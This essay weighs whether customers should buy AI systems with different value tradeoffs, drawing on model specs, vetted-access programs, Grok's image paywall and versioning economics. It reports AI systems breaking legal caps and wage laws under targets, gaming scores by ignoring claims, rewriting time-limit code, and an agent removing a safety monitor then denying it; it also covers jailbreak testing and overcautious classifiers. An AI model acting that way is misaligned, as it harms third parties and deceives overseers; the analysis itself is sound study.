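# Should customers be able to buy AI systems with different value tradeoffs?

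## What does it mean to buy an AI system with different value tradeoffs?

An AI system's value tradeoff is how it weighs one interest against another, such as the customer's time against a stranger's safety. These tradeoffs regularly affect people other than the customer. A system that writes software chooses how thoroughly to check it before it handles strangers' records, and an assistant that negotiates a better price for its user takes that money from the other party. Developers shape these tradeoffs through training and instructions, and they could sell systems with different ones, as they already sell stronger and weaker models at different prices. Whether they should depends largely on who would be harmed.

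Suppose a firm buys an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions, to write software. The agent has two settings. To use invented figures, a job on the cautious setting takes 10 hours and has a 0.1% chance of leaking the personal data of the firm's customers. On the fast setting, it takes 6 hours and has a 1% chance of a leak. Over 1,000 jobs, the fast setting saves 4,000 hours and raises the expected number of leaks from 1 to 10. The nine extra leaks would expose the data of customers who had no say in the choice and may not know the agent exists.

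Those people are third parties, because the AI system affects them though they neither bought it nor use it. They bear an external cost, a harm or risk that a sale or choice puts on third parties without their agreement or compensation. Some of the damage from a leak falls on the firm, which may lose business or pay a fine, and the firm will count those losses. Dividing 4,000 hours by nine leaks gives about 444 hours per leak, so the firm gains from the fast setting whenever a leak sets it back by less than 444 hours of work, however much the leak harms the people in the database. If the firm explained the two settings to its customers and gave a discount to everyone who accepted the fast one, the cost to those customers would no longer be external, although leaks would be just as frequent.

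Tone is different because it affects only the customer who sets it. If a customer makes the same agent's progress reports blunt, nobody else reads them. Some risk settings also affect only the person who chooses them. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites the model portfolios that the broker Charles Schwab shows to ordinary investors. In hypothetical figures for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grows to $892,028 in the aggressive portfolio, with a maximum loss of 44.4%, and to $389,519 in the conservative one, with a maximum loss of 14.0%. An AI investment agent could offer the same options, and a customer who picked the aggressive one would bear the losses in a bad year.

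In many settings, an AI system can harm both its user and other people. A personal assistant that botches a dinner booking harms only its user, as Clatterbuck and colleagues note, but the same assistant also sends e-mails, which can harm the people who receive them. Even what counts as "cautious" can depend on whose risk is considered. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose passenger hates being late. The car works out that going 30 mph over the limit gives the best chance of arriving on time, so speeding is cautious for the passenger but reckless toward everyone else on the road.

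It can also be hard to predict which settings will affect other people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. Some asked for friendly bargaining and others for lowball offers. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for those sellers' higher asking prices, but the choice of model did affect them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals as just as fair. This was a small pilot with volunteers who had agreed to let an agent bargain for them, so a worse price is a much less clear case of external cost than a leak. Still, a customer would probably see the stronger model as a better product, even though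 part of its advantage in the pilot was a worse price for a colleague.

### What can vary

The most literal thing to vary is the weight that a system gives to other people's interests. Let *w* be that weight, with 0 for ignoring strangers and 1 for counting them equally with the customer, and let *H* be the damage one leak does to them, measured in hours of work. Leave aside the firm's own losses. Per job, the fast setting saves 4 hours and adds 0.009 of a leak, so an agent that weighed the two would go fast when

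4 > 0.009 × *w* × *H*, or in other words when *w* × *H* is below about 444.

If a leak does damage worth 1,000 hours, an agent with *w* = 1 takes the slow route and an agent with *w* = 0.4 takes the fast one. Real systems generally have no explicit *w*. Training produces something like it only indirectly, so buyers can't easily tell what weight they are getting.

Separately, an agent has a risk profile, which is how much chance of a bad outcome it will accept for a given gain. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with two bets on a fair coin. One wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but nearly everyone cares which one they get. Similarly, two coding agents could give strangers' interests the same weight and still differ on whether to take a shortcut that almost always works but exposes the whole database once in 10,000 jobs.

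AI systems can also differ in their threshold for refusing harmful requests. Developers set this threshold with safeguards, which are training, filters or rules that stop a model from helping with certain harmful requests. Loosening the safeguards lets a customer get help with more of these requests, but it needn't change how the agent does ordinary jobs that nobody intends to be harmful.

A system that refuses harmful requests can still behave badly when left alone. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) ran eight models through 828 simulated economic decisions, in which the agents acted through software tools. In one job, the agent managed a portfolio under a legal cap on how much it could put into a single asset. All eight models refused when the user asked outright for a breach of the cap. When the user only gave a target for returns, two of the models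 broke the cap in 92% and 94% of cases, and two more did so in over 30%. Some writers had been more optimistic. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), which treats accidents under well-meaning users separately from malicious users, argues that alignment training makes it increasingly unlikely that an agent with an innocent objective will carry out a plan that overtly harms anyone.

That was the sharpest contrast in the study. Over the whole benchmark, six of the eight models broke rules more often when the user asked them to, so a model's refusals are some guide to its conduct. But a firm choosing between the cautious and the fast coding agent would learn little from a list of the requests each one refuses. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.4, and the rates may be different for later systems.

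### How a customer might get a different version

A seller could put the fast setting in a tier, a version of the product sold at a given price or subscription level, or let every user switch it on or off, whatever they pay. It could also offer vetted access, giving a customer a less restricted version because of who they are and what they do rather than what they pay. For example, a hospital's security team might qualify for help in attacking its own network. Large buyers can also negotiate contracts with terms that aren't on any price list.

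Each of these could apply to any of the things that vary, but the seller learns more from some than from others. The seller learns that a customer values a setting if they buy a higher tier to get it, and learns at least something about what they will do with it by vetting them.

Writing on the subject has mostly been about user control. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven ways to set an agent's risk profile, ranging from an agent that fully copies its user's attitude to risk to a single profile that the developer sets for everyone. The options in between include copying with guardrails, defaults that the user can partly adjust, and a menu of agents with fixed profiles. None of the seven depends on what the user pays, though a developer could price the agents on the menu. Philosophers have similarly debated whether owners of self-driving cars should choose how their cars weigh lives.

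Customers can also change an AI system's value tradeoffs just by setting a target. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives the example of a customer-support agent that quietly ignores valid claims because refunds lower its score. Ling and colleagues measured a similar effect by having agents set wages for 30 rounds. They tightened the labor-cost target every ten rounds, until it was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five of the eight models then paid an illegal wage in at least some rounds, and one did so every time. None did when the target stayed at its starting level. The simulated employer never asked for an illegal wage, and the workers it would have hurt were third parties.

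### Direct and social alignment

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals count. A system has direct alignment when its goals match those of whoever runs it, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals fit society's broader goals and take into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

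They illustrate the difference with a developer who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, then finds that it makes users more politically polarized. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he learns of it and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed instead. The software and the polarization could be the same in both cases.

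External costs are the difference between the two kinds of alignment. On the fast setting, the coding agent is directly aligned with a firm that wants speed, and the nine extra leaks are external costs that direct alignment doesn't count. More of the usual engineering won't remove them, because it makes the agent follow its customer's wishes more exactly, including the wish for speed.

A setting can have an external cost without being wrong. Korinek and Balwit want such costs weighed, but they think eliminating them all would often be undesirable. Their example is a company whose AI system takes customers from a rival. The rival loses heavily, yet the system counts as socially aligned because society permits competition. Likewise, if each leak did only ten hours' worth of damage, nine leaks would do 90 hours' worth while the fast setting saved 4,000 hours, so a simple sum of everyone's welfare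 would favor that setting. The people whose data leaked could still object that nobody asked them. Korinek and Balwit concede that such sums can miss considerations of duty and that no procedure will turn everyone's preferences into one complete ranking. They rely instead on the choices that nearly everyone would rank the same way, and where society agrees to leave people free, they let those who run AI systems choose for themselves. On that view, some variation between customers is legitimate, within limits set by how far people agree.

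Other writers draw the lines a little differently. Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, count the developer as a party with its own interests. They call a system misaligned if it "disproportionately" favors the user at society's expense, or if it unduly limits the user for the sake of a collective goal. Assistants, they write, should be "loyal but not too loyal". The first condition depends mostly on the word "disproportionately", and they acknowledge that it leaves open who decides what is proportionate. Jonker (2023) also uses the phrase "social alignment", for the effects that even well-aligned systems have, and argues that AI safety research has neglected them.

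LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives third parties a stronger claim. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to align it, and he counts the people it affects among its principals, the economists' term for those on whose behalf an agent acts. If he is right, the people in the firm's database are owed both a suitable value of *w* and some way to contest it.

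### From advice to action

None of this is unique to AI, since firms have always been able to rush jobs at other people's risk, but more of the work now runs without a person in between. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that a chatbot affects the world mostly through the human who reads its answer. A programmer can discard careless advice from a chatbot, whereas an agent runs the code itself.

An agent also repeats its errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares a clerk who misreads a page and places one bad order with an agent that misreads the page and keeps ordering until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. The paper treats expected harm as the product of four factors: the chance of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and how far an error spreads before anyone looks. The percentages in the coding example measure only the chance of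 failure. If the firm gives next year's agent access to more databases, the fast setting's expected harm to third parties grows even if its leak rate stays at 1%.

Sometimes the people affected can't tell whom to complain to. *Who Owns This Agent* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service, slowing it down for other users. That company sees the traffic but can't identify the account behind it.

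A more skilled agent has more ways to meet a target, including ones its customer never considered. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) reports that an AI research assistant with a strict time limit tried to rewrite the code that imposed the limit instead of finishing the task. A fast setting adds the same pressure for speed. Korinek and Balwit expected this difficulty in 2022, when most AI systems still did narrow jobs such as ranking search results. Until then, society had relied on rules for the people who run AI systems, which works if those people obey the rules and their systems do what they intend. Korinek and Balwit argued that as agents took over more decisions, some rules would have to apply to the systems directly.

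## What can customers already change, and on what terms?

The companies that make AI systems have written some rules about what customers may change. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. In both documents, what a customer may change depends mostly on the customer's role. A user types requests into a finished product. An operator is a business that builds such a product on an AI company's model and gives the model instructions, which outrank the user's. (OpenAI calls operators "developers".) Paying more for the same role brings no extra authority.

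### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI issued the current version of the Spec on October 29, 2026. It starts from five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and operators can change, and that OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need protection.

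The Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels in the previous version, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Root rules are at the top. They come only from the Spec, and no customer can override them. Next are system rules, which only OpenAI can set and which can vary by product or the user's age. Operators' instructions come next, then users'. At the bottom are guidelines, which even an implied request can override. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it can swear, even though nobody has mentioned the guideline against swearing. Some other defaults change only if the instruction is explicit.

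OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an example from each end of this ranking. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a default against abuse, but a request for help making a bomb should run into a hard safety boundary. The roast insults the person who asked for it, while the bomb could hurt other people, so in these two cases the ranking matches the distinction between harm to the customer and harm to others.

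Root rules mostly forbid certain kinds of conduct. The 2025 version lists contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the ranking. Mowshowitz found that the new version puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private personal information. The revision did not change the "red lines" against using the models for things like terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. Outside the prohibited categories, the model should normally do what the customer asks.

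The rules would probably allow the coding agent's fast setting. The firm accepts a higher chance of a leak but doesn't ask the agent to expose anyone's data, and a list of forbidden acts hardly covers that kind of risk. The closest principle in the Spec is "Control and communicate side effects", which OpenAI moved in October from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the move, though he reports an answer from Claude Opus, an AI model, that it changed nothing in practice, given what users could already do. That may be right, since the principle never specified how many leaks are too many. But under the current ranking, users can waive a protection that exists partly for other people.

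OpenAI added a root rule that the model should treat its side effects as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. This stops an agent from taking risks just because it guesses that nothing is at stake, but it doesn't limit the risks that a customer can knowingly accept.

The new text on bad decisions is also mostly about the customer. OpenAI wants the model to point out what a user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them. One of its examples is an angry e-mail that the user might later regret sending. The recipient has a stake in it too, but the example focuses on the sender's regret. Other parts of the Spec do cover such people. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes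 attending to the circumstances of those affected. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do when the values conflict. A firm deciding how fast its agent should work mostly has to resolve such conflicts.

Operators get broad latitude. In 2025 OpenAI justified this partly by arguing that an operator that imposes overly restrictive rules on its users will lose them to competitors. That is a reasonable argument about users, who can leave, but competition doesn't help the people in the operator's database. They have no subscription to cancel, and they may like the low prices that careless software makes possible.

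In 2025, OpenAI promised that customization in its own consumer products would never override anything above the guideline level. It encouraged operators to follow the same rule but didn't require it. Operators reach the model through OpenAI's API, a paid interface for other companies' software, and some operators are their own only users. The model can't detect whether a separate user exists, so a person who wants an operator's authority can often buy it by opening an API account.

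All of this describes OpenAI's aims. The company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin notes that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also puts more weight on the model's judgment in situations its instructions don't cover. A target such as "finish by Friday" creates such a situation, because the customer has said nothing about leaks.

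### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic relies on judgment even more. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as an attempt to give Claude a character. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) still has a short list of hard constraints that no customer can remove. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* gives the example of significant help with a bioweapons attack. Other constraints cover attacks on critical infrastructure and sexual material involving children.

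Within those limits, operators can change Claude's defaults, for instance by allowing violent scenes in a fiction-writing app. They can also restrict what Claude does and decide how much their users may change. Users can ask for crude language or blunter feedback. Anthropic wants Claude to scrutinize requests to loosen its behavior more than requests to be more careful, so a user who makes an unverified claim can more easily make Claude stricter than looser.

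Anthropic wants Claude to weigh harm to third parties by considering how likely, severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, and whether they consented. If a legal activity is dangerous only to the user, Claude should generally respect the user's choice. Anthropic also expects Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, who wouldn't harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf. This approach is closer than the Spec's ranking to a rule based on who would be harmed.

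The outsiders still can't give Claude instructions. Anthropic defines Claude's "principals" as itself, operators and users, and says Claude should take third parties' interests into account. LaCroix wants to count the people a system affects among its principals, and would presumably find this too weak because someone in the firm's database can't contest how Claude weighed their interests.

If the firm asked Claude for the fast setting, the lack of consent and the number of people in the database would count against agreeing. The low probability of a leak on any one job and the firm's ordinary business reason for wanting speed would count in favor. Anthropic doesn't publish weights for these considerations, so a firm would have to test the model to find out what *w* it was buying.

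Anthropic says it also has some models for specialized uses that don't fully fit the constitution, and that it assesses them against the document's core objectives. A large enough buyer may press for its own terms, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with the company.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic started selling one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of organizations that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). They differ in their safeguards, and customers can't pay to remove Fable's.

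Fable's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for possible misuse. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation, using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 takes over in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the rest Fable performs about as well as Mythos.

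That average is of little use to a biologist. Anthropic chose to divert most requests related to biology and chemistry because it wanted to release the model quickly and hadn't yet found a narrower filter it trusted. If 3% of all sessions were about biology and the classifiers diverted every one, the overall figure could still be under 5%, even though biologists would hardly ever get an answer from Fable.

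Anthropic made the coverage this broad because the same skill can help or harm. It tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Its models outperformed specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Gene therapies use this kind of virus to carry genes into cells, so a good prediction can help people develop treatments, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A classifier often can't distinguish the two purposes from the request alone.

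The cyber safeguards did well in testing. In Anthropic's evaluations, Fable made no progress on offensive cyber tasks, though in those runs the safeguards blocked responses outright instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. A bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding weaknesses, ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around the safeguards. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

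Members of Project Glasswing get Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. Through this vetted-access program, Anthropic works with the US government to give selected defenders its strongest models, and it planned to let more security organizations apply. Anthropic also planned a separate program to give a small number of life scientists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. Checking a virologist's work gives the seller no reason to offer her help breaking into networks, since she has no obvious need for it.

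The vetted version doesn't appear to be more selfish. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior, such as deceiving people and going along with misuse, and found a low level of it. It expects the same of Fable because the underlying model is the same. Vetting changes which requests get through, but as far as anyone has shown, it doesn't change *w*. For example, a hospital's security team can get help attacking its own network without also getting an agent that cares less about patients' records.

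Charging the same price for Mythos and Fable also weakens Anthropic's incentive to approve doubtful applicants. If Mythos cost five times as much as Fable, Anthropic would earn more each time it approved one. At equal prices, it earns more only if the customer then sends the model extra work.

Access to the model did depend on payment. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans until June 22 and planned to charge extra for it after that, until it had enough computing capacity to include it again. For both models, Anthropic would also keep all traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests, and no customer could pay to avoid this. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train on it.

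Anthropic later suspended access to both models, apologized to customers, and then restored access. Vetted customers lost access along with everyone else, so passing the checks did not guarantee continued access. In November 2026, the company released version 5.2 of both models under the same names.

OpenAI's vetted access relies more on verifying identity. It opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, several models before GPT-6 Astra. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could apply for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could request an invitation. Members still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibit stealing data, deploying malware and testing other people's systems without permission. When OpenAI expanded the program in April, it argued that a company shouldn't decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It wanted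 to admit as many legitimate defenders as it could verify, whereas Anthropic started with a short list of partners and widened it slowly. The two companies disagree partly about how much access a verified identity should justify, and the Grok case bears on that question.

### Grok's paywall

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to show women in bikinis or less, and some of the pictures were of children. Grok posted the results publicly. On January 9, it began telling users on X that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images.

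One argument for the paywall is that subscribers have usually given X a name and a means of payment, so the police have a better chance of finding someone who makes an illegal image. People who know that may not try. X made this argument a few days later, saying the restriction would help hold abusers accountable. The paywall also reduced the number of people who could use the feature on X, and probably the number of images as well.

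A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that the change turned the ability to create unlawful images into a "premium service", and called it insulting to victims. The objection is hard to answer because a woman in an altered photograph is a third party, and she is no better off if the person who altered it has a subscription. X would also be earning money from a feature that hurt her, whatever it intended.

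The paywall didn't let X identify everyone who made images, because people who hadn't paid could still use Grok's separate app and website. People planning something illegal had the most reason to go there, since they could avoid giving X their payment details.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. Two days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. Only paying subscribers could still make other images through that account. Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation, and the European Commission opened its own on January 26. In early February, Reuters reporters who tested Grok could still sometimes get sexualized images of people, even after telling it that those people hadn't consented.

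Fable's classifiers screen requests by content, and Anthropic then relaxes them for certain people. X's original paywall applied regardless of content, so free users couldn't generate even a picture of a lighthouse, while subscribers could still generate images that undressed strangers. X's later rule restricted requests by content and made no exceptions. The lack of exceptions makes sense because vetting customers is useful only when some of them have a good reason for asking. Network defenders need to attack their own systems, but probably no profession needs sexualized pictures of people who haven't consented.

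### What each test shows about the risk

In its constitution, Anthropic suggests that when Claude can't identify who sent a request, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response to the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt people. Claude can answer other requests even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little harm with the answer.

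This can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the share of senders who would use the answer to hurt someone, *B* the benefit of answering an honest sender, and *D* the damage done by answering a malicious one. Answering everyone does more good than harm when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *D*, or in other words when *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *D*).

If *D* is a million times *B*, the threshold is about one in a million. Testing customers helps third parties by lowering *p* among those who pass, or by reducing the number of malicious customers. Honest customers who fail the test lose the benefit *B*.

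Suppose 10,000 people want help exploiting a type of software flaw, and 100 of them plan to attack somebody else. All the figures here are invented. A fee deters 80% of the honest people but only 40% of the attackers, who expect to make money. A free identity check deters no honest people and three quarters of the attackers, who fear being traced. A check on profession admits 1,500 honest people and one attacker. The last two columns show the total benefit minus the total damage, in units of *B*, for a moderately harmful flaw and a very harmful one.

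| Who gets help | Honest users | Attackers | Attackers' share | Net result if *D* = 200 | Net result if *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9,900 | 100 | 1.0% | −10,100 | −90,100 |
| Anyone who pays | 1,980 | 60 | 2.9% | −10,020 | −58,020 |
| Anyone who proves their identity | 9,900 | 25 | 0.25% | +4,900 | −15,100 |
| People in the right profession | 1,500 | 1 | 0.07% | +1,300 | +500 |
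| Nobody | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Payment does badly in this example. It stops 40 attackers, but those who remain are almost three times as dangerous per person, and the net result for the moderately harmful flaw hardly changes. If three quarters of the paying attackers also gave up for fear of being traced, 15 would remain and the loss would shrink from 10,020 to 1,020. But that improvement comes from the name attached to the payment, which the seller could ask for without charging. A card is also weaker evidence of identity than a passport, because cards can be prepaid, borrowed or stolen.

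An identity check reveals almost nothing about what a customer plans to do. It works by deterring misuse, so it is most effective on people who have something to lose and live where the police can reach them. A criminal group abroad with a stolen passport may not care. In the table, the identity check gives the best result when *D* is 200 and a bad one when *D* is 1,000, because 25 attackers are tolerable in the first case and far too many in the second. A seller therefore has a reason to use different tests for different abilities. If OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much damage one bad customer could do, that might also explain some of the gap between OpenAI's broad program and Anthropic's narrow one.

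Profession is better evidence, since it gives the customer an ordinary reason for the request and often an employer or a license to lose. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* discusses a user who says she is a nurse. If saying so works, word will get around, so in the long run the claim is useful evidence only when it is hard to fake. In general, the essay recommends picking a rule that still works when users know it. A long and consistent chat history might meet that standard, but a job title typed in the first message doesn't. Even a true claim doesn't rule out misuse, since a real nurse can want to poison someone and a real security engineer can sell what he finds.

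The seller would most like to know the customer's purpose, because the risk to third parties depends directly on it, but purpose is also the hardest thing to check in advance. A defender and an attacker can send the same request, and both will say they are defending. The seller can learn more by asking for proof that the customer controls the network, or by watching what happens next. Anthropic keeps a 30-day record of traffic partly for this reason, since it can see a plan in a series of requests that it couldn't see in any single one. The drawback is that honest customers also have to let the seller keep their work for a month.

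The firm with the coding agent would pass all of these tests, because it would pay on time, prove its identity, belong to a respectable profession and describe its purpose truthfully. The tests screen for people who mean harm, and the firm just wants its software sooner. To protect the people in the firm's database, a developer would have to limit the setting itself or check how the agent does the work.

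### Customers who get refused

The strict tests hurt honest customers. In the table, checking professions turns away 8,400 of them to keep out 99 attackers. Anthropic concedes that Fable's safeguards are stricter than ideal, sometimes catch harmless requests, and will frustrate some users. A security researcher who asks about a flaw in her own code may get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable. That is better than a refusal, but she loses most on long, complex tasks, where Anthropic says Fable's lead over its other models is largest.

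The vetted programs help some of these people more than others. An infrastructure company can join through a partnership, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have no employer to vouch for him, and a biologist at a small institute may wait a long time for one of the few places. Their work could be as useful as that of the organizations admitted first. Checks on profession tend to measure how established applicants are, because that is easier to verify than how careful they are.

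Refusals can also hurt third parties. If the volunteer can't find a flaw in his software, the people who rely on it stay exposed, and an attacker could find it first. In the constitution, Anthropic warns Claude against assuming bad intent on thin evidence or citing unlikely harms, and says that being unhelpful has real downsides. But the classifiers are separate systems, and in June Anthropic set them to err toward caution.

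How much these refusals protect third parties depends on what the refused customers do next. Some honest customers will accept the weaker model or join a waiting list. An attacker can try a stolen account or use a model that another seller offers without safeguards.

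## Does the economics of product versions still hold when other people bear the cost?

In economics, "versioning" means selling several variants of one product at different prices so that buyers sort themselves by how much they are willing to pay. Economists generally approve of it when it brings in customers whom a single price would shut out. They judge it by adding the seller's profit to the buyers' gains. That method is adequate for printers and stock quotes, which rarely hurt anyone besides the buyer and seller, but it leaves out the people whose data might be leaked by a coding agent that rushes its work.

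### How buyers sort themselves

Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, notes that the first copy of software, a film or a dataset is expensive to produce and later copies are nearly free, so the cost of a copy is a poor guide to its price. The seller would like to charge each customer what the product is worth to them, but often can't tell who values it most. It therefore offers everyone the same menu of versions and uses their choices to learn how much they value the product.

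The seller has to price the menu so that each group of customers prefers the version meant for it. In *Versioning*, Shapiro and Varian (1998) imagine a seller of information with 40 impatient customers and 60 patient ones. An impatient customer would pay $100 to have the information immediately and $40 to have it late. A patient customer would pay $50 for the immediate version and $30 for the late one. If the seller offers only the immediate version, the best price is $50, which brings in $5,000 from all 100 customers.

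Suppose the seller instead offers the immediate version at $100 and the late one at $30. An impatient customer would gain nothing by paying $100 for something worth $100 to him, but would gain $10 by buying the late version, so he chooses the late one. To prevent this, the seller has to cut the price of the immediate version to $90. It then earns $3,600 from the impatient customers and $1,800 from the patient ones, or $5,400 in total. Economists call this requirement a self-selection constraint, meaning that each buyer must like the version meant for them at least as much as the others at the prices offered.

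The cheap version therefore limits what the seller can charge for the expensive one. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, worked out how a monopolist responds. In their model, a customer who cares about quality to degree *θ* gets a benefit of *θ* × *q* − *p* from a version of quality *q* at price *p*. If the seller starts with the cheap version at the quality its buyers would choose in a competitive market, and lowers that quality by a small amount *Δ*, it has to cut the price a little but saves almost as much in production costs. The cheap version is now less attractive to customers who care more about quality, so the seller can raise the price of the good version by *Δ* times the difference between the two groups' values of *θ*. The seller therefore always gains by making the cheap version somewhat worse than it would be under competition, while keeping the best version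 just as good.

Some sellers go to extra trouble to make a product worse. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) collects cases of this, and Varian retells two of them. IBM sold a cheaper laser printer with a chip that made it wait, so it printed five pages a minute instead of ten. Federal Express typically made a second trip to an address rather than deliver a standard package before 10 a.m.

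According to McAfee's *Pricing Damaged Goods*, selling a damaged version of a product isn't profitable if it is worth the same fraction of the full version to every customer. It is more likely to be profitable when the customers with the most money to spend also mind the damage most. This may well be true of AI systems that favor their buyer, since a ruthless agent is more useful to a company that negotiates all day than to a family that books two trips a year.

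### When versions leave everyone better off

Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Policy*, use a newsletter of gossip about software developers to show that versions can be good or bad for buyers. In their first case, 100 impatient readers would pay $20 to read it on Wednesday and 1,000 patient readers would pay $6, but by Friday it is worth only $5 to anyone. If the publisher sells only a Wednesday edition, its best price is $6, which earns $6,600 from all 1,100 readers. If it charges $20 on Wednesday and $5 on Friday, it earns $7,000. The second plan adds no new readers, and the 1,000 patient readers get the newsletter two days later, when it is worth $1 less to each of them. The publisher gains $400, but the 100 impatient readers each pay $14 more and lose $1,400 in total, so the combined benefit to publisher and readers falls by $1,000.

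The second case has 1,000 impatient readers and only 100 patient ones. A publisher with one edition would charge $20 and ignore the patient readers. Adding a $5 Friday edition brings in 100 new readers and $500, and nobody pays more or waits longer than before. If the newsletter cost $20,100 to produce, it couldn't exist without the second edition. Shapiro and Varian conclude that versions are likely to be good for society when they let the seller serve new customers. Deneckere and McAfee also found that damaged goods can leave everyone at least as well off, although Varian notes that the conditions for this are much stricter with many kinds of customers.

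The newsletter does affect third parties, the developers it gossips about. Suppose each extra copy causes them $6 worth of embarrassment. Then the 100 new readers get $500 of value from the Friday edition, but the developers lose $600, so society is $100 worse off in the case that looked like a clear success. New customers are a good sign only if serving them doesn't harm outsiders, because otherwise each one adds to the harm.

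### Firms and households

Varian uses "quality" to mean any characteristic of a product that consumers want. An AI agent that takes more from strangers on its customer's behalf has higher quality by that definition.

Suppose one seller offers an AI agent to 100 firms and 100 households. The impartial version gives strangers' interests the same weight as the customer's, and the self-favoring version gives them less. Every customer values the impartial version at 20. Firms value the self-favoring version at 50 and households at 22. Production costs nothing.

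If the seller offers only the impartial version, it charges 20 and earns 4,000. If it offers both, at 20 and 50, households buy the impartial version, firms buy the self-favoring one, and the seller earns 7,000. The menu passes the self-selection test. A household would lose 28 by buying the expensive version, and a firm does equally well with either, so a penny off the self-favoring version is enough to make the firm choose it. The seller doesn't need to damage the cheap version, because firms value it at no more than its price. On the usual accounting, offering both versions creates 3,000 of extra value and leaves no buyer worse off.

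Now suppose each sale of the self-favoring version does 40 of harm to third parties. The 100 sales do 4,000 of harm, so total welfare is 3,000, less than the 4,000 from selling the impartial version alone. If the harm per sale is 25, total welfare is 4,500, and selling both versions is better than selling only the impartial one. The break-even point is 30 because that is how much more a firm values the self-favoring version. Below 30, selling both versions raises total welfare, but the people harmed are still uncompensated. At 25, they lose 2,500 while the seller earns 3,000 more.

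Requiring the seller to give every customer the same version would make things worse in this example. The seller would pick the self-favoring version and charge 50, since that earns 5,000 and the impartial version earns only 4,000. Third parties would suffer the harm from the same 100 sales as before, and the households would get nothing. Such a rule helps third parties only if it also specifies which version everyone gets.

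Competition doesn't protect third parties either, and it removes the accidental protection they got from the monopolist's high price. With several sellers and no production costs, prices would fall toward zero. The households would then switch to the self-favoring version, which is worth 22 to them, compared with 20 for the impartial one. Each household would gain 2 by imposing a cost of 40 on other people.

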